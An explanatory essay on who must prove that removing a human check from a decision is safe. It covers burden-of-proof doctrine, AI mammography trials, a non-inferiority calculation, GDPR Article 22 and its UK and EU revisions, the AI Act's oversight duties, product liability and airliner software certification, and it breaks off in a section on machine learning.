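# Who bears the burden of proof when a human is removed from a decision loop

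## What it means to carry the burden of proof for removing a human check

The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence is missing or inconclusive. It comes from the courtroom, but it matters wherever people have to decide before all the facts are in, including when machines replace human checks. Software can do part, and sometimes all, of the work of a second radiologist reading a mammogram, a co-pilot watching the captain land, a loan officer reviewing an application, or a moderator reading a post before taking it down. When an organisation wants to remove the person, the burden of proof determines whether someone must show that the change is safe or that it is unsafe.

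Who must prove what depends on the default, meaning what the law or the regulator allows when nobody has proved anything. A human-required default requires a person to take part in the decision until someone shows that removing them is acceptable. An automation-permitted default lets the machine decide alone until someone shows that it does unacceptable harm.

Disputes about automation often conflate four questions that a rule can settle separately: who must provide the evidence, how strong it must be, what the machine has to match, and whether anyone examines the evidence before the machine goes into use or only afterwards. Two people can agree that "the company must prove it is safe" even if one wants a large trial against a team of specialists before launch and the other wants a file of test results that an inspector opens after an accident.

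### Producing evidence and persuading the judge

American lawyers divide the burden of proof into two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence at a given stage of the case. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced at the end of the case.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) concerned only the burden of persuasion. Brian Schaffer's parents thought their Maryland school district's education plan for him did not meet his needs, and they wanted the district to pay for a private school. After three days of evidence, an administrative judge found the case close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the district bore the burden. The same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents because the district now lost a tie. The Supreme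 Court eventually put the burden back on the parents, on the ordinary principle that whoever asks for a change in the present state of affairs should bear the risk of failing to justify it.

That principle is awkward for automation because it can put the burden on opposite parties depending on when the dispute starts. Before launch, the company that wants to drop a human reviewer is asking for a change. A year after launch, the machine is the status quo, and whoever complains about it is asking for a change.

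Lawmakers can also shift the burden of producing evidence without shifting the burden of persuasion. Under *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, part of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party facing a presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it originally. If a law presumed that an unreviewed credit model made a mistake when it refused a loan, the lender would have to produce its test records, but the applicant would still lose if the evidence were then evenly balanced. Producing evidence also doesn't by itself meet the burden of persuasion, so a manufacturer that gives a regulator ten thousand pages may still fail to persuade it.

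### How strong, against what, and when

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side carrying the burden to meet it. This is a separate question from who carries the burden, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) shows. A food distributor had paid its sales representatives no overtime and argued that they were exempt as outside salesmen, which the law required the employer to prove. The trial court had demanded "clear and convincing" evidence, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the employer only had to meet the ordinary civil standard, by showing that its claim was more likely true than not. The Court explained that this standard lets the two sides share the risk of error about equally. American civil courts require stronger evidence when a statute or the Constitution calls for it, and in a few unusual cases, such as when the government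 seeks to take away someone's citizenship.

The comparator is the standard the automated system has to match, such as an average clinician, a two-pilot crew, or a fixed failure rate. A program might outperform one tired radiologist but fall short of two rested ones, so a company that picks the comparator can make its burden of proof much easier to meet. The result also depends on whether the system is compared with the human check as the manual describes it or as people actually perform it. If the existing reviewers catch very little, software can match them easily, so even an accurate finding that it does is not very reassuring.

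Prior approval requires someone to examine the evidence before the system may be used, whereas after-the-fact review happens only once there has been a complaint, audit, lawsuit or accident. Prior approval fits naturally with a human-required default, but the two don't have to go together. A rule could require companies to file their tests before launch and still let them proceed unless the regulator proves harm. The statute in the Schaffer case had a "stay-put" provision that kept the child in the current placement until the dispute was over. A dispute about an automated system also needs a rule for what happens in the meantime, and if the dispute is long, that rule may matter more than the verdict.

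### In, on and out of the loop

A human can be in, on or out of the loop, which is the path from input to decision, but usage of these terms varies. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses a broad definition that places anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision in the loop, including someone who only has the power to step in. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a sharper line. A human in the loop must contribute before any decision comes out, while a human on the loop can stop or change decisions that come out by default. A human out of the loop has no way to intervene.

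Changing a reviewer's job from approving actions before they happen to stopping a system that otherwise runs on its own removes part of the human check, even if the same employee does the job at the same screen. If the reviewer falls asleep, the system now keeps running, whereas before the work would have stopped and somebody would have noticed.

Human checks also differ in how much the person can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car's route planner. The planner may offer one route for the driver to accept or reject, offer several for the driver to choose from, or work with the driver throughout on where to go, when to leave and how often to stop. The paper calls the first arrangement trivial monitoring, because the driver can halt the machine but has no other influence on its answer.

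None of these labels guarantees that the person catches any errors. Crootof and colleagues deliberately leave effectiveness out of their definition because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. An effective check is a human review that detects and corrects a meaningful share of the machine's errors. A nominal check exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome. Whether a human is in the loop also depends on how the task is defined, so an organisation can make a human check vanish, or seem to survive, by redescribing the task. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, where the passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor, but no human has been in the loop since lift operators left if the task is only moving the car up and down.

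### Removal by degrees

The mildest form of removal takes away one of two reviewers. This has been tested in breast screening, where European programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk images to one reader and high-risk images to two. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the trial randomised 105,915 women and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with the software, against 5.0 with standard double reading, while the reading workload fell by 44.2%. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested replacing one radiologist with software and replacing both. One radiologist with software found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.04). Software alone found slightly fewer (0.98,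 with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.04), which still met the study's test.

Whether a result meets the burden of proof depends on the claim being proved, as an interim MASAI result shows. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection ratio in the first 80,033 participants was 1.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 1.5, just short of statistical significance. This did not prove that the software improved detection, but it was good evidence that detection had not declined, and the investigators presented it that way.

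Human review can also be reduced to checking a sample of decisions, with someone reading the logs each day or auditing a batch each week. Baum and Laux point out that such a reviewer corrects the system's future behaviour but not the decision already made, so the patient or borrower whose case exposed the fault may not benefit.

A third possibility is for a human to review a decision only when someone complains. Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to involve appropriately qualified staff when handling complaints about content moderation, but, as Verfassungsblog (2025) notes, only after the decision has been made. The first decision can be fully automatic. The person affected has to start the check, so they must know about the decision and think it worth contesting.

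Finally, a reviewer may remain in the loop but stop checking. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses this case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). If an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, a habit psychologists call automation bias, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary in England, which in 2017 began using an algorithm to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but in practice frequently followed the score. Where operators rely this heavily on a system, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the process is automated and design its safeguards as if no human were involved.

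This last kind of removal, in which reviewers stay but pay less attention, is the hardest to apply a burden of proof to. A regulator can see when a company dismisses its reviewers, and a rule can require evidence for that decision. But reviewers don't need permission to pay less attention, and because the process still meets the human-required default on paper, nobody has to justify the change.

### A worked example with 400 and 1,000 patients

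Suppose a hospital wants software to take over from clinicians in checking patients for a disease. In a trial, clinicians check one group of patients and the software checks a separate group. Each group includes 400 people who have the disease. The clinicians find 340 of them, or 85%, and the software finds 336, or 84%. The difference, software minus clinicians, is −1 percentage point.

Nobody expects the two to match exactly, so the regulator has decided in advance to accept software that finds up to five fewer of every hundred patients with the disease. This is a non-inferiority test, a statistical test of whether a new method is worse than the old one by no more than a set margin.

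One point is well inside five, but another 800 patients would have given a somewhat different answer, and the regulator needs to know how different. For each group, statisticians multiply the share found by the share missed and divide by the number of patients. They add the two results and take the square root:

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 400 + 0.84 × 0.16 / 400) ≈ 0.0256, or 2.56 percentage points

That is the standard error, a measure of how much the result tends to vary by chance. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.0 points, to either side of the result, from −6.0 to +4.0.

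The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to read such an interval. The starting hypothesis is that the new option is worse by the margin or more, and the trial has to reject it. The statistical test therefore places the burden of proof on the new option before any patient enrols. To show non-inferiority, the whole interval must lie above −5. This one extends to −6.0, so the trial has not shown non-inferiority, and the clinician stays if the default is to require a human.

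But the trial has not shown that the software is worse, either. The interval includes both zero and a four-point advantage for the software. Anyone who had to prove harm with these results would fail, so an automation-permitted default keeps the software. With the same data, the choice of default alone determines whether the software stays.

If each group instead contains 1,000 patients with the disease and detection stays at 85% and 84%, the standard error falls to 1.62 points and the interval runs from −4.2 to +2.2. The software passes, and both defaults give the same result. At these detection rates, the software starts to pass at about 630 patients with the disease per group.

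| Patients with the disease, per group | 95% interval, in points | Human-required default | Automation-permitted default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −6.0 to +4.0 | Clinician stays | Software stays |
| 1,000 | −4.2 to +2.2 | Software may replace the clinician | Software stays |
| 20,000 | −1.7 to −0.3 | Software may replace the clinician | Depends on what counts as unacceptable harm |

The bottom row shows an unusual case that the FDA also illustrates. With enough patients, the interval can lie entirely between −5 and zero, which shows that the software is both worse and non-inferior. If the law treats any proven loss as unacceptable harm, the supposedly permissive default is the one that removes the software.

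Whether the 400-patient result is sufficient also depends on the standard of proof. Assuming no prior opinion either way, the result can be read as a roughly 94% probability that the software's true shortfall is smaller than five points. That would satisfy a court applying the ordinary civil standard, but it falls short of the 97.5% that the drug regulators' interval effectively requires.

An applicant could game the margin by choosing a wide one; a margin of seven points would have let the software pass with 400 patients. In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which revises the European rules, the European Medicines Agency asks applicants to fix the margin beforehand and justify it by what a loss would mean for patients. If no trial of feasible size can rule out a relevant loss, the applicant should acknowledge that it cannot show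 what it set out to show, rather than choose whatever margin it can achieve. The agency also warns that a badly run trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This raises the risk of a false success in a non-inferiority trial, though not in a trial meant to show that something new is better. The side with the burden should therefore also have to show that its trial could have detected a difference. Both agencies wrote these rules for drugs, but the reasoning applies fairly easily to software.

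Gathering enough cases takes a long time when a disease is rare. The MASAI trial detected about five cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, finding 400 women with cancer in each group would require screening roughly 80,000 women per group, and finding 1,000 would require roughly 200,000. MASAI included 105,915 women across both groups.

In *Schaffer* the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that very few cases end in an exact tie, and Driscoll (2005), the Massachusetts education commissioner, told schools the same. That is surely true for a court asking which side is more likely right, but ties are common when the test is a 95% interval. With 400 patients in each group, the trial will prove neither side's case if the software comes out anywhere from level with the clinicians to about five points behind them. With 1,000 in each group, that range narrows to between roughly two and three points behind.

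## Laws that require a person by default and laws that permit automation

Regulators set many defaults one industry at a time, but a few laws set the same default for banks, employers, hospitals and online platforms. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The UK has recently rewritten its version of the article, and the EU is debating whether to loosen the original.

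### Article 22, clause by clause

The article, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone or predict what they will do, such as whether they will repay a loan.

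Because of the word "solely", Article 22 doesn't apply if a person genuinely takes part in the decision, and the company then needs no exception. This gives companies a reason to have someone click "approve" at the end of the process, so it matters a great deal who has to prove whether that person genuinely took part.

In at least one case, the company had to prove meaningful human intervention. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes how four Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts after Uber's software flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated such intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Placing the burden on Uber fits Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which requires data controllers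 to be able to demonstrate compliance.

The GDPR does not define a "similarly significant" effect, but its preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruiting without human intervention. A song recommendation falls well below that threshold, so a machine can make it alone. Small effects that add up are harder to classify. A website might show someone slightly worse-paid job adverts every day for years without any single decision being significant enough to meet the threshold.

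*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions that let a company automate a significant decision: the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. If the company relies on consent or a contract, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards. Tighter limits apply to especially sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity or religion.

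The exceptions therefore allow automated decisions where the default would require a human to decide. A human reviews the decision afterward, but only for people who ask.

Most of the argument over the contract exception is about the word "necessary". Given enough time and money, a person could make almost any decision that a machine makes. Turki explains that courts can currently consider whether an equally effective human alternative existed when they assess whether a company needed to automate.

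### A prohibition or a right to object

The phrase "right not to be subject" is also ambiguous in a more basic way. It could mean that companies may not automate these decisions unless an exception applies, or that they may automate them until somebody objects.

The second reading has some support because the article sits in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, next to rights that people exercise by asking, such as the right to see their own data. But if silence were enough to permit automation, the exception for explicit consent would be almost redundant. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) says the EU's Court of Justice favoured the prohibition reading in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. The Irish regulator likewise tells the public that automated processing is allowed only under the three exceptions.

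Suppose an insurer uses software to reject 10,000 applications, and 50 of the applicants object. If Article 22 is a right to object, the insurer has to justify those 50 decisions. If it is a prohibition, the insurer needs a valid exception for all 10,000, including those where the applicant never realised the decision was automated.

Even if read as a prohibition, Article 22 of the GDPR does not require companies to get approval before they automate a decision. The GDPR requires them to assess high-risk processing in writing beforehand, but usually no regulator reads the assessment before launch. An insurer, for example, decides for itself that automation is necessary and must defend that view only if someone complains or an authority investigates.

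Article 22 also doesn't require automated decisions to be compared with human ones. An insurer that relies on consent doesn't have to show that its software makes as few mistakes as its staff did, which is the kind of evidence a non-inferiority trial provides. Other parts of the GDPR require fair processing and accurate data, but Article 22 is the one that governs whether a human may be removed.

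### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 later rewrote the section on automated decisions. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted on the legal blog Inside Privacy).

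For most data, a British company can now let software take a significant decision without relying on one of the three exceptions. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, and it must provide four safeguards. It has to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The old approach still largely applies to special category data, the legal term for sensitive information such as health, ethnicity, religion and political opinions. A company that wants to automate a significant decision using such data needs either the person's explicit consent or a contractual or legal ground combined with a substantial public interest. The law firm Slaughter and May describes these rules as more onerous than the relaxed ones for ordinary data.

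When a delivery firm's software closes a courier's account in the EU, the firm has to show that an exception covered the closure, and it loses if its evidence is inconclusive. In the UK, the same closure can be lawful from the start, provided that the firm tells the courier and offers a way to contest it. The duty to inform helps, but a courier who has just lost their income still has to bring the challenge.

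The 2025 Act also defines a solely automated decision, which the GDPR leaves vague, as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO explained what it considers meaningful in draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). It published the draft on 31 March and closed the consultation on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*. The law firm Wiggin notes that the draft interprets "decision" broadly, which brings more systems within the rules.

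The legal publisher Chambers summarises the test for employers as requiring active and genuine human involvement by someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change the outcome. A manager who only hears appeals doesn't meet the test, because the decision has already taken effect. A recruiter who sees every rejection but can't reverse any doesn't meet it either.

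In the draft impact assessment for its guidance, the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations are inconsistent in how they apply meaningful human involvement. The UK's change of default may reduce one cause of this, because a British company using ordinary data has less to gain from passing off a nominal check as a real one. It would avoid only the four safeguards, whereas an EU company would avoid a prohibition.

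### The EU's unfinished revision

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. None of these changes had become law by early December 2026, so the original Article 22 still applies.

The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject" with a statement that companies may take solely automated decisions if they meet one of the three conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted the contract exception to apply even if a human could have made the decision.

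The second change would probably matter more. A company would still have to prove that automation was necessary, but its burden would be much lighter because the existence of a human alternative could no longer defeat its case. Barczentewicz calls this the Commission's "most useful clarification" of Article 22, and there is a reasonable argument for it, since the contract exception would cover almost nothing if the mere possibility of human judgment made automation unnecessary. On the other side, Turki reports a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposals to past workplace cases. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position against the drivers whose accounts it closed, because it could have argued that its contract with them required automated fraud detection.

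The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, pulled back from both changes. Its compromise text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the "right not to be subject". Barczentewicz notes that the clarification about necessity now appears only in Recital 38, part of the explanatory preamble. Recitals influence how courts interpret a law but don't bind them as its articles do, so under this text a company could cite the clarification but not fully rely on it.

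The package could also affect who can meet a burden of proof. Turki describes how six other Uber drivers used their GDPR right of access to ask how the platform matched, priced and rated their work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of its automated systems. The Commission proposed to let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, which might include gathering evidence for an employment dispute. It also proposed a low standard of proof for refusals, under which a company would need only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive.

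The Council's May text requires the company to show that the person had an abusive intention. But its examples of abuse include requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", which an employer's lawyers could try to apply to a worker preparing a lawsuit. A worker who has to prove something about a machine needs records that usually only the employer has.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament is due to settle its own in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The Council, Parliament and Commission can negotiate a final text only after that.

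### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or put them on the market, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act does not generally require a person to make each decision.

The article lists what the overseer must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
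- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or override its output
- stop the system

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. So the provider has to supply a working override, and the deployer has to find someone who knows when to use it and can do so without being penalised.

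In one case the Act goes further and requires a person by default. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The provider carries the main burden of proof. It must document that its system meets the requirements and demonstrate this to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. But for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider assesses the system itself, and no outside body approves it before launch. A provider that follows officially recognised technical standards is also presumed to comply with the requirements they cover, so an authority that doubts the oversight design needs a reason to think that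 following the standard was not enough.

Proof that oversight works is harder to define. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer's workplace, where the organisation and the overseer's motivation can contribute to it. They also doubt that authorities could easily prove that bias had occurred, because for many decisions nobody knows what the correct outcome would have been. They suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people use AI, which would at least give inspectors a more demanding test than whether a manual contains a warning.

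Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, makes a related complaint in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*. A regulator can see that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but this does not show that the overseer could catch an error. Verfassungsblog adds that Article 14 relies on people having almost superhuman abilities. The Act can thus place the burden on the right companies and still accept weak evidence that their oversight works.

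Companies don't have to produce even that evidence yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reported its approval of the amending law on 16 June, and Bauer gives 27 July as the date it took effect. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime and will continue to apply alongside the AI Act, so a lender with a well-designed override button will still need an exception if nobody takes part in its decisions.

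### When a court presumes the defect

The revised Product Liability Directive governs what happens after a product has hurt someone, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

The injured person still starts with the burden of proof. They must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If a scan-reading program misses a patient's tumour, the patient will find this hard to prove, because they can't inspect the program and might not understand the results if they could.

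Under the directive, if the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. A breach of Article 14 might qualify once its duties apply.

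The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, and in practice it will need evidence of how its own system behaved.

How much the presumption helps depends on the country. It helps more where courts normally demand something close to certainty, because "likely" is a much lower standard. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so a patient there who can show that a defect is likely may have nearly won without the presumption.

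The directive also leaves out many people whom Article 22 protects. It compensates for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, but a rejected loan application or a closed driver account does not by itself give rise to a claim. It is aimed mainly at manufacturers, so if a hospital dismissed its second radiologist and relied on the software alone, a patient who blames that decision would usually have to prove the hospital's fault under ordinary national law. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but Bauer notes that the Commission withdrew it in February 2025 and has proposed no successor.

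### Five legal tools

These laws use five different tools to decide when a machine may act without a person.

| Legal tool | Example | What the organisation must show | When an outsider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition with exceptions | GDPR Article 22 | That an exception covers the decision | Usually after a complaint or during an investigation |
| Exclusion by definition | A decision with real human involvement, which is not "solely" automated | That the involvement was meaningful | Usually after a complaint or during an investigation |
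| Individual exemption | Temporary permission for one high-risk system under Article 46 of the AI Act | That exceptional reasons justify using this system now | Normally before use |
| Permission with duties | The UK's rules for ordinary data; Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | That it carried out the duties | Mostly after launch |
| Presumption in court | The Product Liability Directive | That the product was not defective or did not cause the harm, once the presumption applies | After an injury |

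Exclusion by definition deserves the most suspicion because a company can use it without telling anyone. The company labels a decision "human-reviewed", concludes that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply and never looks for an exception. Under the AI Act, providers can similarly argue that a system with a person in the process is too minor to count as high-risk. Bauer reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, this argument fails if the person can't overturn the output in practice.

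An individual exemption, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Under Article 46, an authority can allow a particular system to be used before its assessment is complete, for reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The applicant has to request the exemption, describe the system and persuade an official who can refuse.

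## How autopilots and automatic landing are certified

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of airliner, the manufacturer needs a type certificate from a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The manufacturer has to persuade the regulator that every system whose failure could endanger a flight is safe enough. It carries the burden of proof, so if its evidence is inconclusive, it doesn't get the certificate.

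The standard is also unusual because an autopilot has to meet a fixed failure rate rather than match a human pilot. For the worst failures, that rate is too low to measure.

### One in a billion per flight hour

The main US rule for airliner systems is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers most of the equipment on board, and it requires the manufacturer to work out how each system could fail and what would happen next. The worse the outcome, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance on how to comply, sets out this scale:

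| Severity | Effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

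The rule's term for the bottom row is "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects the failure to happen in the combined lifetimes of all aircraft of that type. The one-in-a-billion figure fits this definition fairly well. If 2,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour would happen 0.12 times on average over the total of 120 million hours.

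EASA's guidance on its own version of the rule describes the rough calculation behind the figure. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators therefore allowed one catastrophic failure per ten million flight hours across all of an aircraft's systems. They made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an airliner has about a hundred potential catastrophic failures, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours. An aircraft with several hundred potential catastrophic failures could meet the limit for each one and still exceed the total.

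No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so a manufacturer can't use a favourable calculation to avoid fitting a backup. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree won't happen, but it doesn't let applicants use probabilities to argue for the exception.

The standard of proof is "convincing evidence" that the catastrophic failure won't occur in service. According to the FAA, a calculation that reaches the target provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence. Applicants also have to justify their assumptions and data.

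EASA's counterpart, CS 25.1309, uses the same severity classes and probabilities. The two texts had diverged in other respects, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, brought them closer. Its main addition concerns latent failures, which nobody notices when they occur. For example, a backup valve might jam and cause no trouble until the main valve fails months later. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure could combine with a second failure to cause an accident. Those rules also did not require inspections for significant latent failures, although the industry already carried out these inspections. Manufacturers must now eliminate such failures where practical and otherwise limit how long they can stay hidden.

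### Three billion hours without a failure

The obvious way to prove a failure rate is to run the system and count the failures. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it survives T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of surviving it:

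T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years of continuous operation. A fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 200 years to accumulate that many, far longer than the aircraft would stay in service. If the system fails once during that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If the manufacturer changes the software, the hours flown with the old version provide little evidence about the new one.

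Two papers from 1993 examined whether there is any way around this for software. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, considered several in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to have separate teams write the same program and take a vote among the versions' outputs. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But experiments had found that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so a manufacturer can't multiply the failure rates without evidence that the failures are independent. To show that simultaneous failures are rare enough, testers would have to test the combined system for about as long as a single program.

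In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini asked how confident a reasonable person could be in a program after seeing it work. If that person starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees the program run for t₀ hours without failing, their model gives it a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 10,000 hours without a failure, which is more than a year of continuous running, the program has only a 50% chance of surviving the next 10,000 hours and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving the next billion.

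Someone who starts with a good reason to trust the program can be more optimistic. But Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual reasons, such as careful development, mathematical proofs or the success of earlier programs, could provide nearly enough confidence. They advised against designs whose safety depends on software meeting such a figure.

Both papers show that testing cannot establish that flight software meets the numerical safety requirement, so no applicant could be certified if regulators accepted only test results. Neither paper shows that the software is dangerous.

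### Fault trees, backups and careful programming

The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively. Manufacturers therefore combine tests with analysis, most commonly a fault tree. To build one, an engineer starts with a catastrophic outcome, such as losing all control of the elevators, and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts that could produce it.

Suppose an aircraft has two control channels and can fly with either. Each fails twice in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both in a one-hour flight is

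0.00002 × 0.00002 = 0.0000000004, or 0.4 in a billion

The design passes. A backup replaces a single failure rate that nobody can measure with a measurable rate for each of the two channels. A few hundred thousand hours of bench tests and service records are enough to support a claim about each channel.

But the calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the channels fail independently. If 1% of channel failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a shared power supply, the probability of losing both rises to about 200 in a billion. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to look for shared causes, including fires, leaking fluids, maintenance mistakes and design errors. Engineers can inspect the wiring and separate the power supplies, though this too relies on judgment rather than measurement.

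Latent failures change the calculation in a similar way. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup has already failed unnoticed. The main part must then fail no more than once in a million hours. If the backup fails once in 100,000 hours, someone has to check it about every 100 hours to keep the chance of an unnoticed failure at 1 in 1,000.

Software is harder to fit into a fault tree because it doesn't wear out. Two computers running the same program have the same bugs, so the second computer protects only against broken hardware. Engineers usually rely on development assurance, which means controlling and checking how the software is written, instead of assigning bugs a probability. The industry standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by the worst failure it could contribute to. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none.

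At level A, the developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. The tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if software deploys the brakes only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft is on the ground, the tests must show that changing either condition alone changes whether the brakes deploy. People who did not do the work must check much of it.

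This is good evidence that the program does what its requirements describe. It doesn't yield a failure rate, and nobody has demonstrated that level A corresponds to one failure in a billion hours. Investigators have rarely traced an airliner accident to code that departed from its requirements, which is encouraging, but errors in the requirements themselves can get through the whole process. For software, then, one failure in a billion hours is a goal, and manufacturers meet the standard of proof with a well-documented process.

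### Why machine learning fits badly

Machine learning removes much of what that process checks. For example, nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a runway, so engineers train a camera system to recognise one by collecting labelled images and letting a program adjust millions of numbers until the system succeeds. A reviewer can read every line of code and still learn almost nothing about what the system will do in low sun on wet tarmac. Code coverage tests also lose their value, because processing a single image may run nearly every line.

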